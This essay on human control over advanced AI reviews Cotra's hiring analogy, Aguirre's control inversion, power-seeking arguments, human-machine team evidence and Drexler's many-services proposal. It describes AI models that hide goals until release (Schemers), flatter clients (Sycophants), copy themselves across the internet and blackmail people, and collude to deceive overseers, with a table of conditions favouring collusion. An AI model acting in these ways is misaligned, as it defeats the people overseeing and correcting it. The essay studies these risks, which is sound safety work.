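In Cotra's analogy, the hiring process is training, which searches a vast range of possible models for one that performs well. Developers judge the result mainly by how it behaves. A model that sells financial advice might become a Sycophant, earning approval by putting customers into Ponzi schemes, because the returns look excellent until the schemes collapse. A model trained to design drugs might become a Schemer. It could come to value understanding physics, work out that its trainers would remove this motive if they noticed it, and act helpfully until its release.

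The child is worse off than a developer, who can copy an AI model, test it in thousands of invented situations, partly inspect its inner workings, and retrain it. OpenAI found that its model was doing worse work on safety research, so testers are not yet as helpless as the child. But the child will eventually be as capable as the adults he hired, whereas people may only fall further behind AI.

According to Cotra, optimists object that advanced models may have no long-term goals, that training may find honest models more easily than deceptive ones, and that developers could reward models for reporting each other. Pessimists reply that once Schemers were collectively stronger than people, they would gain more by cooperating with each other. The writer Holden Karnofsky uses the heir analogy in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, but rejects the conclusion that people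 are doomed if transformative AI comes soon. The analogy supports his more modest reading. In it, the child is likely to choose badly, but the choice becomes a disaster only because the child gives one adult control of everything and has no way to take it back.

### Speed, complexity and delegation

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could have almost none of this control over superintelligence, because a hostile system would outwit them and even a perfectly aligned one would think too fast and too deeply for them to direct it meaningfully.

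His main analogy is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of his company. If he takes a week to answer a question, his staff wait 50 weeks, or about a year, for the answer. Suppose a cabinet deliberates for eight hours about a proposal from an AI system that runs 50 times faster than people. For the system, the meeting lasts 8 × 50 = 400 hours, or ten working weeks of 40 hours. If the ministers adjourn until the next morning, the system gets another 16 × 50 = 800 hours, or twenty working weeks. A four-week public consultation gives it 33,600 hours, about 16 years of full-time work.

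This matters most if the system can act while people deliberate. If it has to wait for permission, the 400 hours go into a very thorough proposal, and the drawback of human control is delay. In much of government that delay is tolerable, because a hospital still takes years to build and nobody can tell within a week whether a benefit has reduced child poverty. In cyber defence or financial trading, waiting eight hours might lose most of the advantage of using AI.

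People can also set rules in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* predicts that they will increasingly govern the conditions under which decisions are made instead of reviewing each decision. Legislatures already work this way. Britain has about 500,000 civil servants and 650 members of Parliament, so officials work more than 750 hours for every hour a member works. A ratio of 50 to 1 therefore doesn't by itself make control impossible. But civil servants think at the same speed as members, disagree with each other and leak information, and they don't get ten weeks to prepare each answer when a minister questions them.

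Complexity is a separate problem, because a minister who can't follow the reasoning behind a plan adds little by signing it. Yet people often control things they don't understand. A patient who doesn't know how anaesthetics work can still refuse an operation, or have it and judge afterwards whether the pain has gone. So Aguirre makes a strong case that people can't control how a more capable AI pursues its goals, but a weaker case that they can't choose those goals, at least where they can see the results for themselves.

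Delegation may be the hardest part to resist. Aguirre writes that competitive races and economic pressure push people to hand decisions over, so AI will increasingly absorb power instead of granting it. In a 1966 passage quoted by Muehlhauser, a writer named Cade made a similar point about governments. He argued that a nation gets poor advice if it restricts what its machine knows, but surrenders its judgment to the machine if it tells it everything. A nation that holds back may also end up dominated by those that did not. People could lose influence this way even if no AI system sought power.

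Aguirre accepts that developers might build a controllable superintelligence by using formally verified systems, which have mathematical proofs about what they will do, and by extending their abilities slowly. This would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. In that case, the obstacle would be people's unwillingness to make the change rather than a law about intelligence.

### From AI gaining power to humans losing it

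Bales argues that AI systems could gain power without disempowering humans, because "power" has two meanings. "Power-to" is the capacity to do many things, and "power-over" is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. When one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is disempowered by definition. But one party can gain power-to without disempowering others. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and also enables the patients to do more.

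The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. That is a reason to seek power-to. It doesn't follow that people lose anything, and Bales finds that the simple argument slides from one meaning to the other. To reach human disempowerment, it needs further claims, which depend on the kind of loss:

| Kind of loss | How AI systems might cause it | What makes this likely |
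|---|---|---|
| Domination | They control people in order to use their labour or prevent interference | People are still useful or dangerous to them, and force works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | They take the resources that people need to live well | Their goals have no natural limit, so they always want more |
| Disenfranchisement | They, and not people, decide how civilisation develops | Their goals cover long periods and very large scales |

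Domination depends on AI ability falling within a narrow range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Weak systems could not control people, and very strong ones might have little reason to, because they would not need human labour or fear human resistance. Even within the zone, force would be risky, since people could fight back with the AI systems they controlled or ally with some systems against others. Trade might be a safer way for a system to achieve its goals.

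A very strong system could still harm people without controlling them, by taking the resources they need to survive. This risk depends on the system having goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. A system trying to make as much money as possible, forever, might have a use for a country's farmland, which would not help one asked whether to buy a particular stock within the next minute.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a more direct reason to expect humans to lose control. Some kinds of power, including military power, are zero-sum, so one side can gain only what the other loses. People would also use whatever power they had to disable a misaligned system, which would give it a reason to disempower them.

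Final authority over a society is similarly zero-sum, because two parties cannot both hold it. But a system can be enormously capable without having that authority. It would have to take it or be given it, and each possibility needs its own evidence. Bales considers the existing arguments for the strongest claims speculative and the question unsettled. He also describes a case in which people keep Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity could still govern itself in that case, though it would have no say in most of what happened.

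### Generals, managers and regents

People with less force or expertise sometimes command people with more, and these cases can test the premise that the more capable side wins. Economists call the party with authority the principal and the party that acts for it the agent.

Most armies could overpower their governments within days, yet many have obeyed civilians for generations. Soldiers share a country with the civilians, are paid from taxes that civilians approve, and obey a general only while they expect others to do the same. Governments can also replace a general. In April 1951, during the Korean War, President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur and gave his command to Matthew Ridgway, whom the army obeyed at once. When Spanish officers seized their parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos ordered the garrisons to stay loyal. Most did, and the coup collapsed the next day.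 In Chile in 1973, by contrast, the commanders of the armed forces and the national police acted together, and the military ruled until 1990.

These protections carry over to AI only if the systems can be divided. An army of copies of one model might have no garrisons that stayed loyal when others rebelled, and if a disobedient system were replaced with another copy of itself, there would be no obedient successor like Ridgway. Systems with different designs and owners might check each other, unless colluding were easier.

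Shareholders, who know much less about a company than its managers do, rely on audited accounts, the right to replace directors, pay that rises with the share price and the threat that a rival will buy the company. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued in 1932 that shareholders in many large American companies had already lost control because ownership was widely scattered. Enron's managers hid its debts until it went bankrupt in 2001. The courts sent its former chief executive to prison, but the shareholders did not get their money back.

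The right to dismiss an agent also gives little control to a principal who can't manage without it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which had a duty to a nonprofit mission and not to shareholders, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A government that ran its hospitals and tax offices on a single AI system would be in a similar position, with no other staff to call on.

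*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would extend the law of agents to machines by giving AI systems the duties of a professional adviser. The systems would have to be loyal, be open about what they do, and obtain informed consent for important decisions. Such duties restrain human advisers partly because a court can take away their money, licence or freedom. A court could fine an AI system's developer, but it could threaten the system itself only with modification or shutdown. If the system cared only about its objective, that threat would give it a reason to avoid detection as well as to comply.

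Regents are the closest match to Cotra's story, because they rule for a child who can't judge them. Philippe d'Orléans governed France for the young Louis XV from 1715. He stood to inherit the throne if the boy died, but he handed over power in 1723. Richard, Duke of Gloucester, became protector of the twelve-year-old Edward V of England in 1483 and took the crown within three months. For many landed estates, English common law tried to remove the temptation by giving guardianship to the nearest relative who could not inherit. The counterpart for AI would be a system whose goals gave it no use for more power, which again requires getting the objective right.

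Regents also show how hard it is to tell Saints from Schemers. In Chinese tradition, the Duke of Zhou ruled for a young king and then gave power back. Wang Mang, another regent, modelled himself on the duke and took the throne in AD 9. The poet Bai Juyi later wrote that if both had died sooner, nobody would have known which of them was sincere.

A regency ends when the heir grows up, and this usually protects the heir because nobles who want a lawful succession have a date to enforce. If the regent can postpone that date, the arrangement fails quietly. The Hōjō family ruled Japan for more than a century as regents to the shoguns, and kept its position partly by installing children as shogun and sending them away once they grew up. People would not outgrow their need for a superintelligent regent, so they would need some other way to set the end of its term.

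As these cases show, weaker parties have often kept authority for generations, so the premise is not a general law. But the stronger parties in these cases were all human. They needed the cooperation of many others and were not much cleverer than the people they served.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Some critics reject the argument's starting point. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but their better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool that adds to human power. They argue that people need to limit the power they give to AI systems, and can do so with audits, monitoring, restricted access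 and fail-safes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can outdo people in most real tasks by as much as it does in chess. They predicted that it would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. These are among the skills that matter most for gaining power. The proofs of famous conjectures show that there was plenty of room above human ability in mathematics, but they provide little evidence about politics, where chance and missing information limit everyone.

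Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes a broader attack in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He denies that a machine could have truly general intelligence, that it would develop wants of its own, such as self-preservation, or that greater powers of calculation would give it unlimited power over physical resources and institutions. An AI system depends on chips, electricity and buildings, all of which people control.

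Russell answers the point about self-preservation with his coffee example. Ord answers the point about physical resources by arguing that words are enough to gain power. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won power by convincing others to fight for them, not by their own strength. Ord imagines an AI system that hides copies of itself across the internet, takes over insecure computers, steals money and then pays or blackmails people to act for it. Human criminals have already done each of these things, which makes the early steps believable but doesn't show that the system would beat defenders who had AI of their own.

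Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people dismiss the danger because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks the deeper problem is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. This is a good reason to worry even if Mueller is right about what machines want. But it does not support the claim that the less capable party loses control, because the people directing such a system might be more firmly in charge than any government before them.

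A better reply is that people may give AI systems power without the systems having to win it. A welfare agency gets faster decisions if it lets a system approve payments, and more of them if the system can also change the rules, move money and give orders to other software. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that each of these permissions is a human choice, but their remedy works only as long as people keep refusing permissions that would save them time and money, even after their competitors start granting them.

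## What a human in charge adds beside a better machine

People will find it easier to keep refusing such permissions if having a human in charge improves the results. In some fields, machines have outperformed people for years while people kept the final decision. Evidence from these fields mostly suggests that once a machine is clearly better at a task, a human who can overrule it tends to make the decisions worse.

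Whether a human and a machine do better together depends on which of them the pair is compared with. Suppose a doctor alone diagnoses 70% of patients correctly, an AI system alone 90%, and the doctor using the system 80%. The system has helped the doctor, which researchers call augmentation. A pair shows synergy only if it beats the better of its two members, and this pair scores 10 percentage points below the system alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that a study can demonstrate synergy only if it tests the human alone, the machine alone and the pair.

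### Chess teams

After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player consults a chess-playing program, or engine. Admirers called these teams "centaurs" and cited them as evidence that people would stay useful beside better machines. From 2005 to 2008, "freestyle" tournaments let the teams play against engines running alone, and the teams generally did better. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) attributes this partly to the teams' choice of openings, use of time and advance analysis.

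The teams' superiority was less clear in their moves than in their results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan checked games from those years with a stronger engine released in 2013. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched its choice of move. But when Regan ranked performances by average error size, the teams did slightly worse than engines playing alone.

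By 2014, human-engine teams had only a small advantage over chess engines playing alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds of that year's Freestyle Battle, the teams had won 24 games against engines, drawn 59 and lost 13, which gave them 56% of the points. Part of their lead was luck, because they had the white pieces more often and scored 20 of their 24 wins with them. The engines also used opening moves that people had prepared, so the comparison shows only what humans added during the game.

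Some interventions did harm. Nickel lists operating mistakes and lost time, and describes a player who missed a win by trusting his engines too much. They rated the position as a draw, so he exchanged pieces. His opponent had seen another engine examine a queen check that would have won the game for the player. In later tests, one leading engine took three minutes to find the check and another took 80. The player could overrule his engines but had no easy way of knowing that he should.

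The engine Zor finished first at the Ultimate Challenge in 2017. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a participant writing as Ozymandias calculated performance ratings after 20 rounds of 2600 for Zor and 2589 for the best team that had played every round. With an 11-point lead, Zor would be expected to score about 51.6% against that team, and 20 games are too few to show whether so small a difference is real. So the teams had probably lost their advantage by then, at least at that speed of play.

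In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any engine. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning a game in which the engines of the time recommended castling. That would have led to an ending where Edwards had an extra pawn but the opponent could still draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning ending that was too far ahead for the engines to calculate. But engines based on neural networks have since made such wins very rare.

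Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, which ended in 2022, with 14 draws and two wins. One win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) found just one ordinary win among the 120 games left after setting those aside. The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), all ten wins resulted from one player's sudden death, and ten other players share the title.

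These finals show that even the best human operators can now rarely gain an advantage over one another. They can't show whether the humans did harm, because no engines played alone and perfect play in chess may lead to a draw.

People also used to help by choosing between chess engines that gave conflicting advice. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) points out that a program can now do this. Researchers combined up to ten AI systems trained for different strategies, and the combination played better than AlphaZero, the program they had started from.

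People disagree about how far the results from chess apply to other work. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports a prediction by the writer Gwern that no human-machine team would stay useful for more than ten years, because the human would become a liability. A commenter objected that it is hard to generalise from games with limited options and full information. Gwern replied that in that case Kasparov and others should not have drawn general lessons from chess either. That is a fair point against those who cited the teams as good news, but it doesn't answer the objection. Evidence from other kinds of decisions is more useful for settling the question.

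### Experiments on other decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The measure was Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

On average, pairs of a person and an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = -0.23). Where people were better than the AI system, the pair did better than either alone, with a gain of 0.46. Where the AI system was better, adding a person led to a loss of 0.54 compared with using the system alone.

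In two tasks from a single study, the AI system was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every answer the system gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than a machine at a task are also bad at telling when the machine is wrong. Showing people the machine's confidence or reasons made no significant difference on average.

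The kind of task also mattered. Pairs lost accuracy when they chose between fixed options (g = -0.27) but seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. A minister who approves or rejects a machine's proposals is choosing between fixed options, while drafting a policy with the machine is closer to creating something.

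In more than 95% of the combinations, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI system's answer. Later research on medical diagnosis suggests this arrangement may be part of the problem. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because they make different kinds of errors, which partly cancel out.

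Less accurate judges can improve on a machine's decisions by voting with it. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, two doctors are each right 80% of the time, and the errors of all three are unrelated. A majority of the three is then right 92.8% of the time. The vote improves on this machine only if each doctor is right more than 75% of the time. If the machine is right 99% of the time, each doctor must be right more than about 91% of the time.

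The diagnostic study shows that people can improve a machine's decisions even when it is better than they are. But they may do this best as voters in a pool, without a veto, so the result supports human participation more than human control.

Any advantage from human input may also not last. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* argues that the boundary between helpful and harmful human input moves as machines improve. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used systems from 2023 or earlier. Today's systems are better than people at more tasks, so the loss those experiments showed from pairing a person with a better machine probably applies to more of them.

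### How good a supervisor has to be

A competent supervisor can make a good machine less accurate, because there are many more right answers for her to override than errors for her to correct. Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Its supervisor corrects 30% of its 100 errors, which adds 30 right answers, but she also overrides 5% of its 900 right answers, which removes 45. Together they get 885 right, or 88.5%, compared with 90% for the machine alone.

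More generally, if the machine is right with probability a, and the supervisor corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly overrides a share w of its right answers, the pair's accuracy is a(1 - w) + (1 - a)c. This equals the machine's accuracy alone when c = w × a/(1 - a). The table applies this to better machines, with the same supervisor in the second column.

| Machine alone | Machine with this supervisor | Correction rate needed to break even | Highest affordable override rate if she catches every error |
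|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 9 times the wrong-override rate | 11.1% |
| 99% | 94.35% | 99 times | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 999 times | 0.1% |

When a machine is right 99% of the time, even a supervisor who catches every error would do more harm than good if she also overrode more than about one in a hundred of its right answers. By the same arithmetic, the machine would have no reason to defer to her in the off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a human switch it off.

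The formula also applies to the hotel reviews. If the participants corrected 30% of the system's errors, they must have wrongly overridden about 17% of its right answers to end up at 69% accuracy.

But accuracy counts every error equally. In the first example the supervisor fixes 30 errors and causes 45, so she is worth having if the errors she fixes are on average more than 1.5 times as harmful as those she causes. A welfare official might reasonably accept several needless payments to prevent one family from wrongly losing its income. With the 99% machine, the errors she fixes would have to be more than 16.5 times as harmful.

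A supervisor can also limit the damage if the machine breaks down. If a fault cut its accuracy from 90% to 50%, she would raise it to 62.5%, assuming her own rates stayed the same. That gain would make up for her mistakes on ordinary days only if the machine were faulty more than about one day in nine. She would do much better to leave individual answers alone and step in only when she had evidence of a fault.

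### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting provides a test outside the laboratory. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind AI model predicted storms' paths more accurately overall than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts did.

The center's forecasters consult the model but still issue the official forecast themselves. Judged only on the path, their forecasts would apparently have been better if they had followed the model more closely, though one season is a small sample.

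Forecasters consider more than the expected error. They usually avoid large swings from one forecast to the next, because a path that jumps back and forth could lead local officials to order an evacuation, cancel it and then order it again. Some of the lost accuracy may come from keeping the forecasts steady.

The forecasters also decide which stretches of coast to put under a hurricane warning, normally 36 hours before dangerous winds are expected. They forecast the flooding that the storm will push ashore, and explain to officials how uncertain all of this is. Even with a more accurate path, someone has to weigh the harm of warning too much coast, which makes people leave home needlessly, against the harm of warning too little, which may leave them in danger. Most of this work would remain if the center published the model's path unchanged, so the case for human forecasters is much stronger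 for issuing warnings than for predicting the path.

### Albania's AI "minister"

At the hurricane center, people hold the office but rely increasingly on a machine's judgement. Albania appeared to try the opposite. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, the contracts a government awards to private companies. Diella had previously helped people obtain documents through the government's online portal. Rama said gradually moving decisions on tenders from the ministries to Diella would make the tenders free of corruption.

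Diella had much less legal power than its title suggested. Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people eligible to sit in parliament, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. He was also politically accountable for Diella, which a state agency, the National Agency for Information Society, had developed. The government did not explain how humans would oversee Diella or how it would stop someone from manipulating the system.

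Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and protested when Diella addressed parliament by video. In December, anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's director and deputy director placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations did not involve any decision by Diella. But they show the plan's weakness, since a system that scores bids impartially cannot prevent corruption if a dishonest official writes the bid requirements.

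Diella had the title of minister, but people kept the legal authority and the responsibility, so it is poor evidence about whether a machine can govern well.

### Judging facts and choosing goals

Each of the performance comparisons relies on an answer that someone can check. The rules of chess define winning, a hotel review is either genuine or fake, and a storm eventually reaches land somewhere. A parliament choosing between less child poverty and lower taxes has no such answer, so a machine can't be 90% accurate at making that choice. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* concludes that people beside a far better machine become an "asymmetric error channel" for individual decisions, with few chances to help and many to do harm, but may remain valuable for setting objectives and for governance. Chess supports the conclusion about individual decisions but can't support the one about objectives,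 because players don't choose what counts as winning.

*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, describes an American government health programme that pays companies to use AI to quickly reject requests for "wasteful" treatment. They point out that officials could equally use AI to approve necessary treatment faster. A more accurate system would do either job better, but its accuracy is no reason to prefer one job to the other. Greater accuracy also would not settle whether better judgement gives a machine the right to choose.

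The goal also affects individual cases. Before such a system can decide how readily to refuse a request, someone must decide how many wasteful treatments are as bad as one patient wrongly refused. An official might do best to leave every request to the machine, but would still have to set that number. The experiments did not test how well people would set it after years of not deciding cases themselves.

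## Many AI systems instead of one: Drexler's AI services

A health programme could use several AI systems instead of one to judge requests for treatment. One system could read the patient's records, another could estimate how much the treatment would help, and a third, from a different company, could check the estimate for mistakes. Officials could replace any one of them and keep the others.

Yet people who argue about who will govern usually assume a single AI decision-maker. This assumption comes mainly from an idealised picture of rational choice and from an argument about what happens when one AI project gets far ahead of the rest.

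### Where the single decision-maker comes from

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if to maximise the expected value of a single quantity, called utility. Researchers borrowed this picture to reason about advanced AI before anyone could build it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that people who modelled AI on the human mind removed human values and weaknesses but kept, without noticing, the role that a mind has in a person's life. So they tended to assume that an AI system would exist as an individual, learn from its own experience, improve by changing itself, run continuously and pursue goals in the wider world. Engineered systems need not do any of this. Developers can train a translation program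 on millions of other people's sentences, copy it as a file and run it only when someone has a text to translate.

The theorem's conditions are easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because inconsistency requires at least two choices. A superhuman translator could therefore be perfectly rational in this sense and have no goal beyond translating the text it is given.

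The other origin is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", which he defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would all count. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably have no close rival, and its system might then gain control of the world. If the change took years, several projects could go through it at the same time. People who assume a single AI without saying how fast they expect this change to be are adopting Bostrom's conclusion without his argument for it.

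Both main answers to the question of who governs are weaker without the assumption of a single AI system. The claim that people govern by setting the machine's objective depends on there being one objective to set. Suppose a tax authority uses an AI system to find unpaid tax, and a million taxpayers use others to reduce their bills. Even if every system does exactly what its owner intends, the country might end up with a tax code that nobody chose and only machines can follow, because no one controls the combined result.

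The claim that a more capable party will displace people depends on AI systems acting as one party. If the tax authority's AI system and the taxpayers' systems work against each other, their combined ability is a poor measure of the threat to human government, just as the combined armies of two countries at war are a poor measure of the threat to a third country.

### Superhuman ability as a set of services

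Drexler calls his alternative Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. AI still becomes superhuman at every task, but it does so as a large collection of services, each of which does a particular job with limited time and resources. The collection grows in stages:

1. Developers automate AI research piece by piece. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as the later report, gave the example of programs that already designed some neural networks better than people could.
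2. Each improvement speeds up the next. The improvement takes place in a shared stock of tools and methods, so no agent has to rewrite itself.
3. Developers use these tools to build services for more and more tasks. One of the services is building new services, which lets the collection as a whole take on any task even if no single system in it can.

Drexler's example of superintelligence without an agent is a translation system with complete knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives. It would translate books on these subjects better than any person, but it would still only turn one text into another.

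AI safety researchers have worried that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that people would divide the research among many systems rather than give it all to one. Some systems would model cells, others would run experiments or compare funding proposals, and patients, doctors, regulators and legislatures would keep their present roles. The system that modelled cells would have no means or reason to kidnap anyone.

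People govern in this scheme by choosing among options. Drexler argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Suppose a parliament wants to reduce child poverty. Systems from several developers each draft a plan and list its costs, benefits and risks. Other systems look for faults in the plans, and one trained on people's recorded reactions to past events predicts what the public would object to. If a plan relied on monitoring what families buy, one of these systems could point out the loss of privacy, and the parliament could then reject the plan or knowingly accept it. The systems could do this work without any information about how much privacy the parliament would give up for less poverty.

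This works only if the advice is honest. If developers reward an AI adviser for the results its client achieves, it may learn to manipulate the client into following its advice. Drexler suggests rewarding the adviser for how well a plan would turn out if the client accepted it, so that the adviser gains nothing from persuasion. But he concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal to clients for the wrong reasons.

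Drexler also answers the objection that people are too slow to direct machines. He accepts that people will have to let machines act in tactical matters such as missile defence, but strategy can be set more slowly. The United States, for example, planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy still allows for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler expects senior officials to keep strategic decisions because the higher the level of a decision, the riskier and less beneficial it is to hand it over.

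That is plausible, but the officials might keep only formal authority if AI systems draw up all the options. Competing systems reduce this danger because one may propose a plan that another leaves out, though they don't help if they all leave out the same plan.

CAIS also does not specify which humans choose. In the talk, Drexler gives the example of a commander who asks for military options with different trade-offs between damage to the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion. A dictator could use the same services. Drexler said he worried less about whether organisations could align their AI than about whether the organisations served the general good.

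### Why a group of agents is not one agent

Some writers on AI safety have assumed that a collection of superintelligent systems would behave like a single agent. Drexler finds the case for this extraordinarily weak. There is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one, and a group of perfectly rational agents can behave in ways that no single rational agent would.

Voting provides a simple example. Suppose three systems rank three budgets. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the group decides by majority, its preferences form a cycle, so its choices don't maximise any utility function.

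Outsiders can also deal with the members of a group separately. A parliament could show one system's budget to a rival system and ask what is wrong with it. Modeling the two systems as a single agent rules this out from the start, and Drexler considers that the more fundamental objection to modeling them this way.

Drexler says it is circular to argue that the systems would merge because they would have more power together, since a loose collection of services would already have to be an agent to try to become one. His answer works well for translators and other services with narrow tasks. It is weaker for systems that are already agents with far-reaching goals, because two of those might each have a reason to join forces.

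Drexler therefore considers collusion separately. He imagines systems that answer people's questions and might secretly cooperate to deceive them, and lists the conditions that would help or hinder this:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Ask many systems for proposals |
| It works even when some refuse | A single refusal spoils it | Use several critics, any of which could expose a deception |
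| The systems have similar histories and objectives | Their histories differ and their objectives conflict | Train them separately and reward critics for finding faults |
| They meet repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decides once and sees little of the others | Use fixed copies that remember nothing between problems |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their shared situation | Give each system only the information its task requires |

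Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to do most of this, since varied proposals and independent critics also produce better answers. He considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems work out that others like them exist and cooperate without communicating. He replies that such systems would also work out that some of the others were critics with different training, and that an attempt to deceive people would probably fail.

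Experiments with pricing software support parts of the table. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. They colluded less when the researchers added more sellers. Drexler would expect collusion in such a market, where a few similar programs met repeatedly and could see each other's prices. But his worst case depends on systems working out what is in their interest, and these programs colluded without understanding anything about each other.

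### Societies of agents and a fourth actor

Later authors have kept Drexler's idea of many systems but not his emphasis on bounded tasks. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect intelligence to grow more like a city, through billions of people interacting with an even larger number of AI agents. They reject the picture of a single mind that improves itself until it far surpasses humanity.

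Part of their evidence comes from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers report that these models produce something like a debate between several points of view, and that this debate accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, it produces more such debate. This is good evidence that disagreement improves reasoning, but not that separate AI systems would keep each other in check, because every point of view in the debate comes from one model with one owner.

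Evans and colleagues propose controlling societies of AI agents through institutions with fixed roles. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, a labour department's AI system might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's system might test whether another branch's risk assessments met constitutional standards. They warn that without such systems, financial regulators will be using spreadsheets to police trading platforms whose AI systems collude.

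Evans and colleagues compare this to the checks and balances in the United States Constitution. But James Madison, who defended that design in 1788, expected officials to resist the other branches out of a personal ambition to protect their own powers. An AI auditor would have to resist because of its training. Developers could instead give it a stake in keeping its own power, but people fear that same motive could lead to an AI takeover.

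Evans and colleagues write that humans will remain in the loop but do not explain what would keep them there. One of their own examples suggests that a person can be a necessary part of a system without governing it. They write that a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the wider economy.

They also describe how an agent with a hard task can copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. These copies share a history and an objective, so they would be classed as likely to collude under Drexler's table. They might work very well as a team, but a government shouldn't count them as independent checkers.

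Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, depart further from Drexler by arguing that some AI systems are no longer just tools but a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system counts as an actor if others have to adapt to what it does, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass or override it. It needn't be conscious, any more than a corporation is. A market doesn't qualify, because it has no identifiable unit that acts. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes checks and balances among the four actors, drawing on federalism and the separation of powers.

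Including AI in the scheme as one actor partly restores the idea of a single decision-maker. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that diplomats treat a state as a unit even though its decisions come from bargaining between factions. But a state's government can commit it to an agreement, while nobody can do so for all AI systems. The scheme could also draw attention away from a system's owner. If a bank's fraud detector wrongly freezes an account, for example, the customer needs to be able to bring a claim against the bank.

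Their test for an actor is still useful because it shows where Drexler's scheme could fail. Drexler assumes people can replace one service with a competing one, but even a system with a narrow task is hard to replace once an agency has rebuilt its procedures around it.

### How much independent checkers are worth

Checks among AI systems can fail even if no systems collude. Suppose five systems inspect a plan and each misses 30% of the faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given fault is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If instead all five catch or all five miss the fault in a fifth of cases, perhaps because they learned from the same mistaken source, then five checkers are no better than one in those cases. The chance that they all miss a fault rises to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.0024, or about 6.2%, which is about 25 times as high.

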